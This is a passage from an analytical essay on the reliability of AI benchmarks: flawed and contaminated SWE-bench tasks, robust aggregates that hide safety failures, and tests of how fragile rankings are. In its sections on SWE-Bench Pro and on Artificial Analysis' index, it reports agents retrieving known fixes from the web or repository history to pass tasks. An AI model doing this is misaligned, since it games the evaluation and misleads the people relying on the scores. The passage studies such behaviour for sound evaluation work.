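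The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task from the project pylint was to add type hints to diagrams, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. A model that gave its function any other name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered features missing from the description. One of these came from a pull request that fixed three issues in the mathematics library SymPy, but the description covered only one of them. The other seven flawed tasks had miscellaneous problems.

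The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the remaining 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 for being hard to pass, and unfair tests can make a task hard to pass. This selection also tends to exclude tasks whose tests accept incomplete fixes, because o3 would probably have passed them consistently.

Brand and Denain had earlier put the error rate at 5% to 10%. They started from 85 tasks that none of five leading agents could solve, checked 40, and judged 14 invalid. The gap between the two estimates may come from the choice of tasks or from stricter reviewers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still quotes the lower estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

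OpenAI described the 82 tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. If they were all impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But in the Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, put the top score at 93.9%. A model with that score fails about 30 tasks, so it must pass at least about 50 of the 82. Either many of these tasks are less broken than the audit suggests, or the model has information that the task descriptions don't include.

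### Models that knew the answers

OpenAI found evidence for the second explanation in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One task required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, more than six times the gap between models A and B in the worked example.

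OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced the code of one official fix, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix verbatim, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled a task's description and fix from little more than its ID number. GPT-5 had seen the answers, so a judge model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. These results show that all three models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI published examples but no count for each model, and it didn't estimate how the leaderboard would look without the contaminated tasks.

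In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) gave two older Claude models only the text of an issue and asked which files needed editing. This should be nearly impossible without seeing the code.

| Source of the issues | Named every correct file | Named at least one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63–65% | 71–73% |
| BeetleBox (other popular Python projects) | 12% | 43–45% |
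| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17–19% | 35–39% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 8–12% | 30–34% |

The difference is large, but memory may not explain all of it. The gap is much smaller in the last column, perhaps because fixes in the other datasets involve more files, which makes it harder to name them all. The models may also know Django's layout well without remembering particular tasks. Since both models came from Anthropic, the experiment can't show whether contamination favoured one company's models over another's.

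### A benchmark that is nearly half Django

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 repositories, but Brand and Denain found that Django supplies nearly half of them. The five largest repositories supply more than 80% of the tasks, and the five smallest supply about 8%.

Suppose models A and B took a benchmark like this, with 230 of its 500 tasks from Django, and each model's failure rate was the same in every repository. B's 105 failures would include about 48 in Django. If the Django fixes had leaked into B's training data but not A's, B would overtake A by passing only six of those 48 tasks. Passing all 48 would raise its score from 79% to 88.6%. The five smallest repositories together have about 40 tasks, of which B would fail about eight, so a leak from any one of them probably couldn't put B ahead.

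If both models had trained on the Django fixes and remembered them all, A would solve about 446 tasks and B about 443, reducing A's lead from five tasks to three.

This concentration also reduces the effective sample size. If every task in a repository had the same result, the effective sample size would be 1 divided by the sum of the repositories' squared shares of the tasks. Because one repository has 46% of the tasks, it would be less than five, despite there being 500 tasks from 12 repositories.

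### SWE-Bench Pro and its broken tasks

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and in July it retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process labelled 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and labelled 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so any broken tasks among those would be missing from both counts.

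A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes and 144 failures. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model must have passed many other tasks with that label:

| | AI agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks labelled broken | 200 | 249 |
| Fewest of these that the model passed | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks whose main fault was tests that check too little | about 30 | about 69 |
| Fewest passes on tasks with other faults | about 26 | about 36 |

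Tests that check too little make a task easier, so passes on those tasks are no surprise. The last row covers tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, all of which should make a good solution fail. The model may have passed some of these by guessing the hidden requirements, remembering the fix or looking it up. Some of the tasks may also be fairer than their label suggests. We can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right, but it does show that a model can pass some tasks labelled broken, so subtracting all the broken tasks from its failures would give the wrong answer.

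In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and concluded that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix. The agent usually found it on the public web, and less often in the repository's history, which still contained later changes. Jain works on evaluations at Cursor, which sells AI coding software. When Cursor removed the repository history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

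### Corrections that changed the order

Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual with 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Sorting its published scores before and after the restrictions gives these ranks for five of them:

| Model and setting | Original score | Rank | Restricted score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.5% | 8 | 74.4% | 14 |
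| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 9 | 71.6% | 18 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 15 | 76.1% | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 75.3% | 18 | 74.2% | 15 |

Cursor has a commercial interest because it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, but it also published a result that ranked its own model last. The restrictions may have blocked some legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, so leaked fixes may not explain every lost point. Because Cursor closed both routes at once, we can't tell how much the repository history alone contributed.

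The same history problem is well documented in SWE-bench Verified, but no one appears to have measured its effect on that leaderboard. In a Hacker News thread, SWE-bench's team said that it had fixed the bug and that the overall picture hadn't changed. Another commenter pointed out that the team had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check past runs.

There is better evidence for tests that accept wrong answers. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and also repaired the benchmark's parser. The extra tests exposed 92 wrong solutions, 76 of them for tasks from Django or SymPy, though these are also among the largest repositories. After both corrections, 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard changed rank. Amazon's agent had led another agent, devlo, by 275 tasks to 271, but it lost seven passes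 and devlo lost three, which left them tied on 268. Some of these changes came from the parser repair rather than from weak tests.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) went much further. Its system first wrote tests for code that the original tests didn't reach. It then generated plausible but wrong solutions that still passed, and wrote more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing solutions from the 30 leading agents, about one in five. The rejections affected 251 of the 500 tasks.

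All 30 agents changed rank. The leader, ByteDance's TRAE, had been seven tasks ahead of the runner-up, but it lost 83 passes and fell to fifth. The runner-up lost only 60 and moved into first. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, where 1 would mean no change. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 14.6 on Verified, so the harder benchmark didn't have noticeably better tests.

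Some of the new tests may be so strict that they replace one kind of defect with another. The researchers inspected them, found 53 tasks where the tests demanded details of the official fix, and corrected those. Even with those 53 tasks left out, the ranks of 25 agents still changed. But in one of their main examples, a Django task, 25 solutions failed because they couldn't handle a password that wasn't text. The issue, as the researchers summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords, so OpenAI's reviewers might have called that test unfair.

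METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified between mid-2024 and late 2025 and that passed its tests. This isn't the tests' error rate, because maintainers can reject code that works, and the agents had no chance to respond to feedback as a human developer would.

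### Corrections that changed little

Removing the flawed questions from MMLU's virology section changed the order of ten leading models. Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first, and GPT-4 fell from a tie for third to last. But only 43 of the 100 virology questions that Gema and colleagues checked were free of errors. On those 43, the top score of 93% and the bottom score of 86% correspond to 40 and 37 correct answers. Because only three questions separated first from last, the corrected order isn't much more trustworthy than the original.

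The effect on MMLU as a whole is also small. GPT-4 went from three points ahead of Llama 405B in virology to seven points behind. This ten-point swing changes the gap between their overall scores by about 0.18 points if all 57 subjects are weighted equally. Gema and colleagues show that models change rank within the most error-prone subjects, but this doesn't establish that the errors changed the order on the overall score.

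Epoch AI leaves out 16 Verified tasks that don't run reliably on its computers. It calculated that excluding them would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The exclusion could change a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model failed all 16 tasks and passed every other one. The tasks share a fault, but models could already solve most of them elsewhere, so removing them has little effect on scores.

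Contamination can also leave the ranking unchanged if every model benefits equally. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the results of 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks, including MMLU. Rewording should lower a model's score if it has memorised the questions, but make little difference if it has the skill. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

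To check that the method could detect contamination, they applied it to small models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, two of these models fell 10 and 17 places when the questions were reworded, while a model trained only on legitimate practice questions rose two. Among the public models, they found three convincing cases out of 188 in which contamination gave one model an advantage on a benchmark. The largest advantage was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat's on GSM8K. Its score fell about 16 points more than the typical model's when the questions were reworded, and about six points more when they were replaced by new ones.

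This is good evidence that contamination doesn't usually change the order of a long leaderboard much, but weaker evidence that it doesn't change which model ranks first. The 47 models ranged from weak to strong, so most pairs were too far apart to change places, and a move of three places would matter a lot at the top. The models are also several generations old. The method may not suit coding benchmarks, because a model that has memorized a fix can use it however the issue is worded.

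### OpenAI's interest and the makers' replies

OpenAI's models compete on the benchmarks it has criticised, and the company gains if their weak results count for less. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in Artificial Analysis' coding index, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another benchmark because some models had copied fixes from project histories. Codex rose from 65 to 76 on the index and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Artificial Analysis changed the test rather than correcting it, so we can't tell from the new scores how the agents would have ranked on SWE-Bench Pro without its faults. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports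 that OpenAI's retraction followed on July 8, in the week it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

On the other hand, OpenAI criticised one benchmark it had helped to make and another it had recommended, and it used its own model as an example of contamination. Outside researchers have found similar faults. The exact counts depend more on OpenAI's judgment, especially for SWE-Bench Pro, where its two groups of reviewers differed by 49 tasks.

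Scale AI doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the audit. Press answered the criticism of Verified by saying that all benchmarks eventually become saturated, and that developers who haven't reached 93.9% still have room to improve. They may have less room than that if some of the remaining points require a model to know a hidden function name. In a later post, Press (2026) rejected the claim that public data makes SWE-bench invalid, arguing that models scored close to 0% at first and so can't have memorised the answers. The low early scores show that having the fixes somewhere in the training data wasn't enough to pass, but later models are better at using what they remember and could have gained several points from those fixes.

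## Robust aggregates and the failures they hide

Finding groups of contaminated or defective tasks takes a lot of checking, so an aggregate that a few bad groups couldn't move much would help. Medians and trimmed means can limit their influence if evaluators apply them to whole clusters instead of single items. But they suppress real failures as readily as measurement errors, which is a serious drawback in a safety test.

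### Why trimming single items doesn't help

Suppose an evaluator sorts a model's item scores, removes a fraction a of the items from each end and averages the rest. Every score is 0 or 1, so this removes failures from the bottom and passes from the top. If the model's accuracy is p, then

trimmed score = (p − a) / (1 − 2a)

as long as p is between a and 1 − a. The trimmed score rises in a straight line with p, so the models stay in the same order. With 10% removed from each end, model A's 80% in the worked example becomes 87.5% and model B's 79% becomes 86.25%. A still leads by five items, and regrading six results in B's favour still puts B ahead.

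Heavier trimming leaves the two models tied. The interquartile mean, which removes a quarter of the items from each end, gives both 100% because each failed less than a quarter of the items. For safety scores, removing only 5% from each end is enough to turn harmful-response rates of 2% and 4% into zero.

### Averaging within clusters first

Trimming has more effect if the evaluator first averages the items in each cluster and then trims the cluster averages. The breakdown point then counts clusters. For bounded scores, a useful version of breakdown is the point at which bad clusters can push the result outside the range of the good clusters' scores. With the 50 repositories of the worked example, the numbers are:

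| Aggregate of the 50 cluster averages | Clusters dropped from each end | Bad clusters that can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1 (2%) |
| 10% trimmed mean | 5 | 6 (12%) |
| Interquartile mean | 12 | 13 (26%) |
| Median | all but the middle two | 25 (50%) |

The interquartile mean became popular in reinforcement learning after *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended it for comparing programs that learn to play video games. It gave narrower confidence intervals than the median, and a few games couldn't dominate it as they could the mean. On one game, two programs scored more than 50 times the human level. A failure rate can't exceed 100%, so a single repository out of 50 can move the mean by at most two percentage points, and the mean needs less protection from extreme scores than it does in video games.

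A related estimator, the median of means, divides the items into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. *K-bMOM* (2020) notes that one outlier in each of more than half the blocks is enough to break it, and *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (2020) recommends at least twice as many blocks as outliers. When items fail together, the choice of blocks also matters. If the 500 items are shuffled into 50 blocks of ten, items from one faulty repository can land in ten blocks, and items from three can land in 30, which is more than half. Making each repository its own block would confine their failures to three blocks.

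With shuffled blocks, the median of means can do even worse than the plain mean. Suppose each of 50 blocks has eight passes out of ten, and a fault turns one pass into a failure in each of 26 blocks. The median of means falls from 80% to 70%, while the plain mean falls only to 74.8%.

Even at the level of whole datasets, the median protects a ranking less than its breakdown point suggests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place, assuming a perfect score on each. For a typical model, MMLU required 16 of the 57 subjects under the mean and 23 under the median. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, the median was slightly easier to manipulate than the mean, requiring 12 tasks instead of 13. Mean win rate was the hardest to manipulate, requiring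 44.5 subjects on MMLU and 22 tasks on BIG-Bench Hard. Strong models needed far fewer datasets. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could reach first place with five subjects or fewer under the mean, and two could under the median.

### Ten harm categories

Suppose a safety benchmark has ten harm categories with 100 prompts each. Model R gives harmful responses to 1% of the prompts in nine categories and to 60% in the tenth. Model S gives harmful responses to 2% in every category.

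| Aggregate of the ten category rates | Model R | Model S | Model that looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.9% | 2% | S |
| Median | 1% | 2% | R |
| Trimmed mean (one category dropped from each end) | 1% | 2% | R |
| Interquartile mean (two dropped from each end) | 1% | 2% | R |
| Median of means (five pairs of categories) | 1% | 2% | R |
| Worst category | 60% | 2% | S |

R gave 69 harmful responses, 60 of them in the tenth category, and S gave 20. All four robust aggregates rank R as safer. R's median would still be 1% if it failed every prompt in the tenth category and in three others.

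Real results can be just as uneven. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) tested 20 commercial models for Aymara, a company that sells safety evaluations, using 25 prompts in each of ten categories. On average, 95.7% of responses were safe in the misinformation category, but only 24.3% were safe in privacy and impersonation. An interquartile mean of a model's category scores would leave out privacy and impersonation if it were among the model's two worst categories.

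Averaging within a category can also hide prompts that fail repeatedly. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled three responses to each prompt and found high safety scores in every category. But a small subset of prompts accounted for most of the failures, and several prompts failed all three times.

### Why no formula can separate faults from failures

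R's 60% could be a grading error, in which case the median of 1% is about right and the mean is too high, or it could be a real failure. The ten category rates are the same either way, so any aggregate calculated from them alone is also the same, and the median stays at 1% even if the model really fails the category. More generally, any aggregate that hides a fault in m clusters also hides a real failure that produces the same scores in those clusters.

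Robust statistics works best when most of the data measure the same thing. If nine thermometers in a room read 1°C and a tenth reads 60°C, the tenth is almost certainly broken. But harm categories measure different things, because a model can be good at refusing one kind of request and bad at refusing another.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested this on HarmBench using results from 81 models. They asked whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain which models passed which prompts. Three separate tendencies, for direct requests, requests with a longer context and copyright requests, predicted held-out results better, with a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.258 compared with 0.322 for the best version with one tendency. The direct and contextual tendencies correlated at 0.79, but the copyright tendency correlated with them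 at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright results depend mostly on what a model has memorised. A category whose results differ from the majority's may therefore be measuring something real.

### Evidence from outside the score

An evaluator can usually compare scores from several models. If every model fails the same category, a fault in the test may seem more likely than a weakness they all share.

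In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran 13 open models on the prompts from five safety benchmarks and graded every response with all five benchmarks' scorers. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer judged 97.4% of the responses to its own prompts unsafe. The other four scorers put the rate for the same responses at about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12%. The 97.4% rate was therefore mostly due to the scorer, which seems to treat almost any answer as unsafe. Regrading didn't establish the true rate, though, because the other scorers also disagreed widely.

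Models can also share a real weakness. The low privacy scores that Contreras found might reflect one, since many developers use similar training methods. But that test used a strict policy that prohibited any content falsely attributed to a real person, which could include harmless parody. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that benchmarks agreed less about privacy than about any other category. The average correlation between the benchmarks' model rankings was 0.29 for privacy and 0.84 for fraud. So the scores are consistent with either explanation.

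The opposite problem arises when a fault affects only some families of models, as the parser that couldn't read boxed answers did, and makes them appear to have a weakness that the others lack. Stewart and colleagues used a standard check for this pattern, sorting models into three bands by their estimated tendency to refuse and comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's within each band. Thirteen of the 398 usable HarmBench prompts showed a difference between the developers that chance was unlikely to explain. When they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one prompt did.

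That doesn't clear the other 12. If one developer's models do worse on all the copyright prompts, their copyright scores fall, and the check then matches them with other low-scoring models. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that this matching can hide real differences between developers. It would also hide a grading fault that affected the whole category.

Usually, someone has to read the responses or grade them again by a different method. A robust aggregate can help show where to look. R's mean is almost seven times its median, so a few categories account for most of its failures. But once someone has checked those categories, they can correct the fault or report the failure, and there is little reason to use the median as the headline score.

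### Taking safety out of the average

Another approach is to prevent good results elsewhere from offsetting harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures agents on consistency, predictability, robustness and safety, but its overall score averages only the first three. It reports safety separately and treats any deterioration in it as a hard constraint, because an average can hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

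Their safety score is still an average, however:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues count a violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its severity. An agent that does serious harm on 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does an agent with minor violations on 4%. The researchers also publish violations by severity, which would reveal the difference. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, so most couldn't publish such a breakdown.

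Under a hard constraint, a grading error can also disqualify an agent instead of just lowering its average. Rabanser and colleagues use a language-model judge to find violations, so one mistaken rule in its instructions could disqualify every agent. Faulty tasks can have a similar effect. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and when Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, safety scores improved for nearly all the agents. If the minimum safety score had been set between an agent's scores with and without the faulty tasks, those tasks would have disqualified it.

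### Reporting the worst category

The worst-category score would show R's 60%, but it has the lowest possible breakdown point, because a fault in any one category can determine the result. If the judge wrongly flagged 60% of S's responses in one category, S's worst-category score would rise from 2% to about 60%, while its mean would rise only to about 8%. Errors can also lower the score. If the judge missed all the harm in R's tenth category, R's worst-category score would fall from 60% to 1%.

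Choosing the worst result also tends to select errors. *DORO* (2021) describes the same problem in methods that train a model on the part of the data where it performs worst. That part has a higher proportion of outliers than the data as a whole, and wrong labels are a common source of outliers. On one dataset, the training method became stable after the researchers removed the 200 examples that an ordinary model fitted worst.

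Chance has a similar effect when categories are small. Suppose a model's true harm rate is 4% in each of ten categories, and each category has 25 independent prompts. The highest observed category rate will average about 11%, so the model could easily exceed a 10% limit even though no category is weaker than the others. Using more prompts per category reduces this error.

Comparing models by their worst-category scores also requires care. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which tested models on Chinese safety questions, found that the weakest categories differed between models. One model's score might describe sexual content and another's fraud, so the higher failure rate isn't necessarily the more dangerous one. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, avoids this problem by grading each hazard separately, alongside an overall grade based on all the responses.

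For decisions about releasing a model, the worst category is still a better warning than the median. If it raises a false alarm, the developer has a reason to read the responses in that category and should find the fault, whereas a median of 1% would not prompt the developer to read them.

### Measuring how evenly performance is spread

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose reporting a second number, HARMONY, to show whether an average represents the different parts of a benchmark. It runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for more even performance. For k categories,

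Kᵢ = exp[−((sᵢ − μ)/b)²]

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ

HARMONY = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

Here sᵢ is the model's score in category i, wᵢ is that category's share of the items, and μ is the overall mean. The parameter b depends on how far the category scores typically lie from their median, and is at least 0.02. A category far from the mean gets a small K and therefore a small share, p. The last line is the entropy of the p values, which is highest when they are all equal.

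Model R scores well by this formula. Nine of its ten categories have the same rate, so b is at its minimum. The tenth category is so far from the mean that its share is practically zero, and the other nine have equal shares. HARMONY is therefore log 9 / log 10, or about 0.95. It would still be about 0.95 if the tenth category's rate were 10% instead of 60%, because the share is already close to zero at 60%.

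Uzunoğlu and colleagues designed HARMONY to describe how performance is distributed, not how large the differences are, so it is poorly suited to detecting a single dangerous category. A performance profile, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend, preserves the size of the differences by plotting the share of results above each possible score. For R, it would show that one category in ten has a harm rate above 50%.

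HARMONY has two further problems with shared faults. A perfectly even model still scores 1 when a judge adds the same number of false alarms to every category. A fault in only one category gives the same score as a real failure there. Uzunoğlu and colleagues say that a low value can come from either an unbalanced benchmark or uneven ability. They mainly used the measure to compare 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. On those with low HARMONY, removing very similar questions often changed models' accuracy significantly, while accuracy on the others stayed fairly stable.

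### Weighting items by how informative they are

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates a model's ability from which items it passes as well as how many. In the version that Hofmann and colleagues use for their method, Fluid Benchmarking,

probability of passing item j = 1 / (1 + e^−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))

where θ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the item's difficulty and aⱼ is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. The estimate of θ gives each item a weight proportional to aⱼ. Fluid Benchmarking also chooses each new item to be as informative as possible about the model, given its results so far. Doubling an item's discrimination can quadruple the information it provides, so the method rarely chooses items with low discrimination.

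This works well against scattered errors. If the answer key to one question is wrong, strong models tend to fail it as often as weak ones, so its discrimination is low. Hofmann and colleagues found that samples of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions when chosen with Fluid Benchmarking, compared with 0.75 when chosen at random.

Shared faults are harder to handle, because the method assumes local independence, which means that once we know a model's ability, its result on one item tells us nothing about its result on another. A parser that rejects one model family's answers on 100 items breaks this assumption, since those models fail all 100 together. If the family is also weaker on the remaining items, the 100 faulty items will seem to separate strong models from weak ones very sharply. The method may then give the faulty items more weight than the sound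 ones.

A real but unusual weakness can have the opposite effect. If performance on R's tenth category correlates only weakly with performance on the other nine, its items will have low discrimination. An adaptive test would then seldom choose them, and R's 60% failure rate on them might hardly affect the model's estimated ability. A single ability score could underweight HarmBench's copyright requests in this way because their correlations are weaker. Hofmann and colleagues built their method to track general capability during training, where missing one unusual category matters much less than it would in a safety test.

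## Testing a published ranking, and what the test proves

A reader who has the result for every item can find the items a ranking depends on and check whether the failures on them are real or grading faults, which an aggregate score can't show. The reader needs a table with one row per item, listing each model's result, the item's source and how the evaluators graded it. If the score is a plain percentage, the reader can do most of the analysis in a spreadsheet.

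### Running the test on the 500-item example

Suppose the evaluators in the worked example release such a table. A solved 400 items and B solved 395. A alone solved 18 items and B alone solved 13, so their results differ on 31 items. The flip count for deletions is six, as before.

The next step is to label every item by its source, prompt template, topic and grading path (the parser, test program or judge that scored it). The example has 50 repositories and five topics. One test program grades 40 of the repositories, a newer one grades the other ten, and every item uses the same prompt template.

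These labels are useful because items with the same label can have the same fault. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven benchmarks for items on which stronger models were less likely to match the answer key. They read the flagged items and found that the most common cause was a mechanical rule for constructing or checking answers. One template paired a very short correct answer with a detailed answer containing a deliberate error, and the short answer was sometimes worse. Other errors were carried over unchanged from older benchmarks. Scores can also depend on the grading pipeline. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared two evaluation pipelines on the same items and found that, on some benchmarks, one marked responses correct more often than the other.

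The next test, leave-one-cluster-out analysis, removes one cluster at a time and recalculates the scores. Suppose each cluster is a repository, and model A leads model B by four items in one repository, by three in another and by one in each of eight more. B leads by one in each of ten, and the models are level in the other 30. Removing the repository where A leads by most cuts its overall lead from five items to one, so A stays first whichever of the 50 repositories is removed.

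Removing repositories in order of A's lead until B is ahead gives the smallest number that reverses the ranking. Here it takes two. A solved 17 of their 20 items and B solved 10, so without them B leads by 385 to 383, or 80.2% to 79.8%. This greedy search always finds the smallest set when the score is a plain percentage. It can miss that set with a macro-average or Bradley–Terry scores, so trying every combination is safer if there are few clusters. Fifty repositories make only 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Any reversal should be confirmed by recalculating the full ranking, as Huang and colleagues did for Chatbot Arena.

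A reader can also resample whole clusters by drawing 50 repositories at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and calculating A's lead. Over several thousand such samples, A will be ahead in about 75% and B in about 20%, with ties in the rest. The clustered standard error of the lead is 1.3 points, which gives a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.6.

The results depend on how the items are grouped:

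| Items grouped by | Groups | A's lead in each group | Fewest removals that put B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single items) | 500 | 1, 0 or −1 | 6 |
| Repository | 50 | from 4 to −1 | 2 |
| Topic | 5 | 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 | impossible |
| Test program | 2 | 8 and −3 | 1 |

B doesn't lead in any topic, so this ranking would look very stable to someone who checked only topics. Grouping the items by test program shows that A's whole lead comes from the 100 items graded by the newer one. Both groupings are valid, but they test for different faults. An evaluator should choose the groupings before seeing which one gives the more convenient answer.

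The obvious labels can also miss a cluster. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) analysed 1,000 items from a simple deduction test with questions such as which animal Emily is afraid of. The items formed three clusters by model performance, and these clusters closely matched the correct answers. Nearly all the items with the answer "wolf" were in one cluster, and all those with the answer "sheep" were in another. Some models may have been picking the animal that people usually fear instead of deducing the answer. In MMLU-Pro, the same method found patterns that looked more like types of reasoning than school subjects.

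### Reading the decisive items

The last step is to read the items that decide the ranking. In the example, these are the seven items that only A solved in the two decisive repositories. It helps to mix them with ordinary items and not tell the reviewer which are which, because a reviewer who expects to find faults may be too quick to see them.

Suppose B's code works on all seven, but the newer test program rejected it for printing a harmless warning. Regrading puts B ahead, 402 to 400. The reviewer should then check everything else that program graded, including A's failures, before announcing a new leader. If B's code doesn't work, A keeps its lead, but readers should know how much of that lead comes from two repositories.

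On a larger benchmark, statistics can help choose which questions to read. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used unusual patterns in models' responses to direct experts to suspicious questions. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions turned out to be problematic. Land and Bikel report that 95% of their 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled, although a language model made that judgment by combining the assessments of several other models.

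### What the published line should say

If the reviewer finds no faults, an honest summary of the example would be:

*A solved 400 of 500 tasks and B solved 395, a difference of 1.0 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.6, clustered by repository). A did better in ten repositories, B did better in ten, and they were level in 30. B would lead without two of the repositories, or without the ten graded by the newer test program. We consider the models tied.*

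When a lead is narrow or inconsistent, Oh similarly recommends writing "ranks first on this benchmark" instead of "state-of-the-art" and reporting win rates and effect sizes. In *Testing Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) advise analysts whose conclusion depends on a small set of data to report the result with and without that set. They warn against trimming the data until the unusual part fits the rest.

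### The argument from fragility

Readers often move quickly from "two repositories decide this ranking" to "this ranking means little". Set out in full, the argument has two premises:

1. Removing a small part of the benchmark reverses the ranking.
2. Nothing marks that part as less valid than the rest.

The conclusion is that the ranking is not well supported. The procedure above can establish the first premise. The second premise is needed because, if the decisive items were visibly broken, the evaluators should fix or delete them, and the ranking would change because of that correction.

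But the second premise also helps defend the ranking. If the decisive items are as valid as the others, they are good evidence that A is better, and removing them because they favour A biases the comparison.

The argument therefore also requires that a benchmark without those items would have been just as reasonable a test. This is plausible for repositories, because the benchmark's builders chose 50 out of thousands and could easily have chosen 48 of the same ones and two others. It is much less plausible for six scattered items that only A happened to solve, because nobody would build a benchmark that left out exactly those. Even if this requirement is met, the argument applies only to claims about coding ability in general. A still solved more of these 500 items, unless some of the grades are wrong.

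Broderick, Giordano and Meager use the argument in this more limited way in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020). They studied economics experiments, where policymakers want to apply a result to people who weren't in the study. In data on about 16,500 Mexican households, the estimated effect of small loans on business profit was slightly negative, but removing one household made it positive, and removing 15 produced a statistically significant gain. Broderick and colleagues recommend treating such results as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population, rather than discarding them.

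### Close races and unlikely faults

The objection that every close ranking is fragile by this standard is correct for single items in a plain percentage score, because the flip count is little more than the gap between the two scores.

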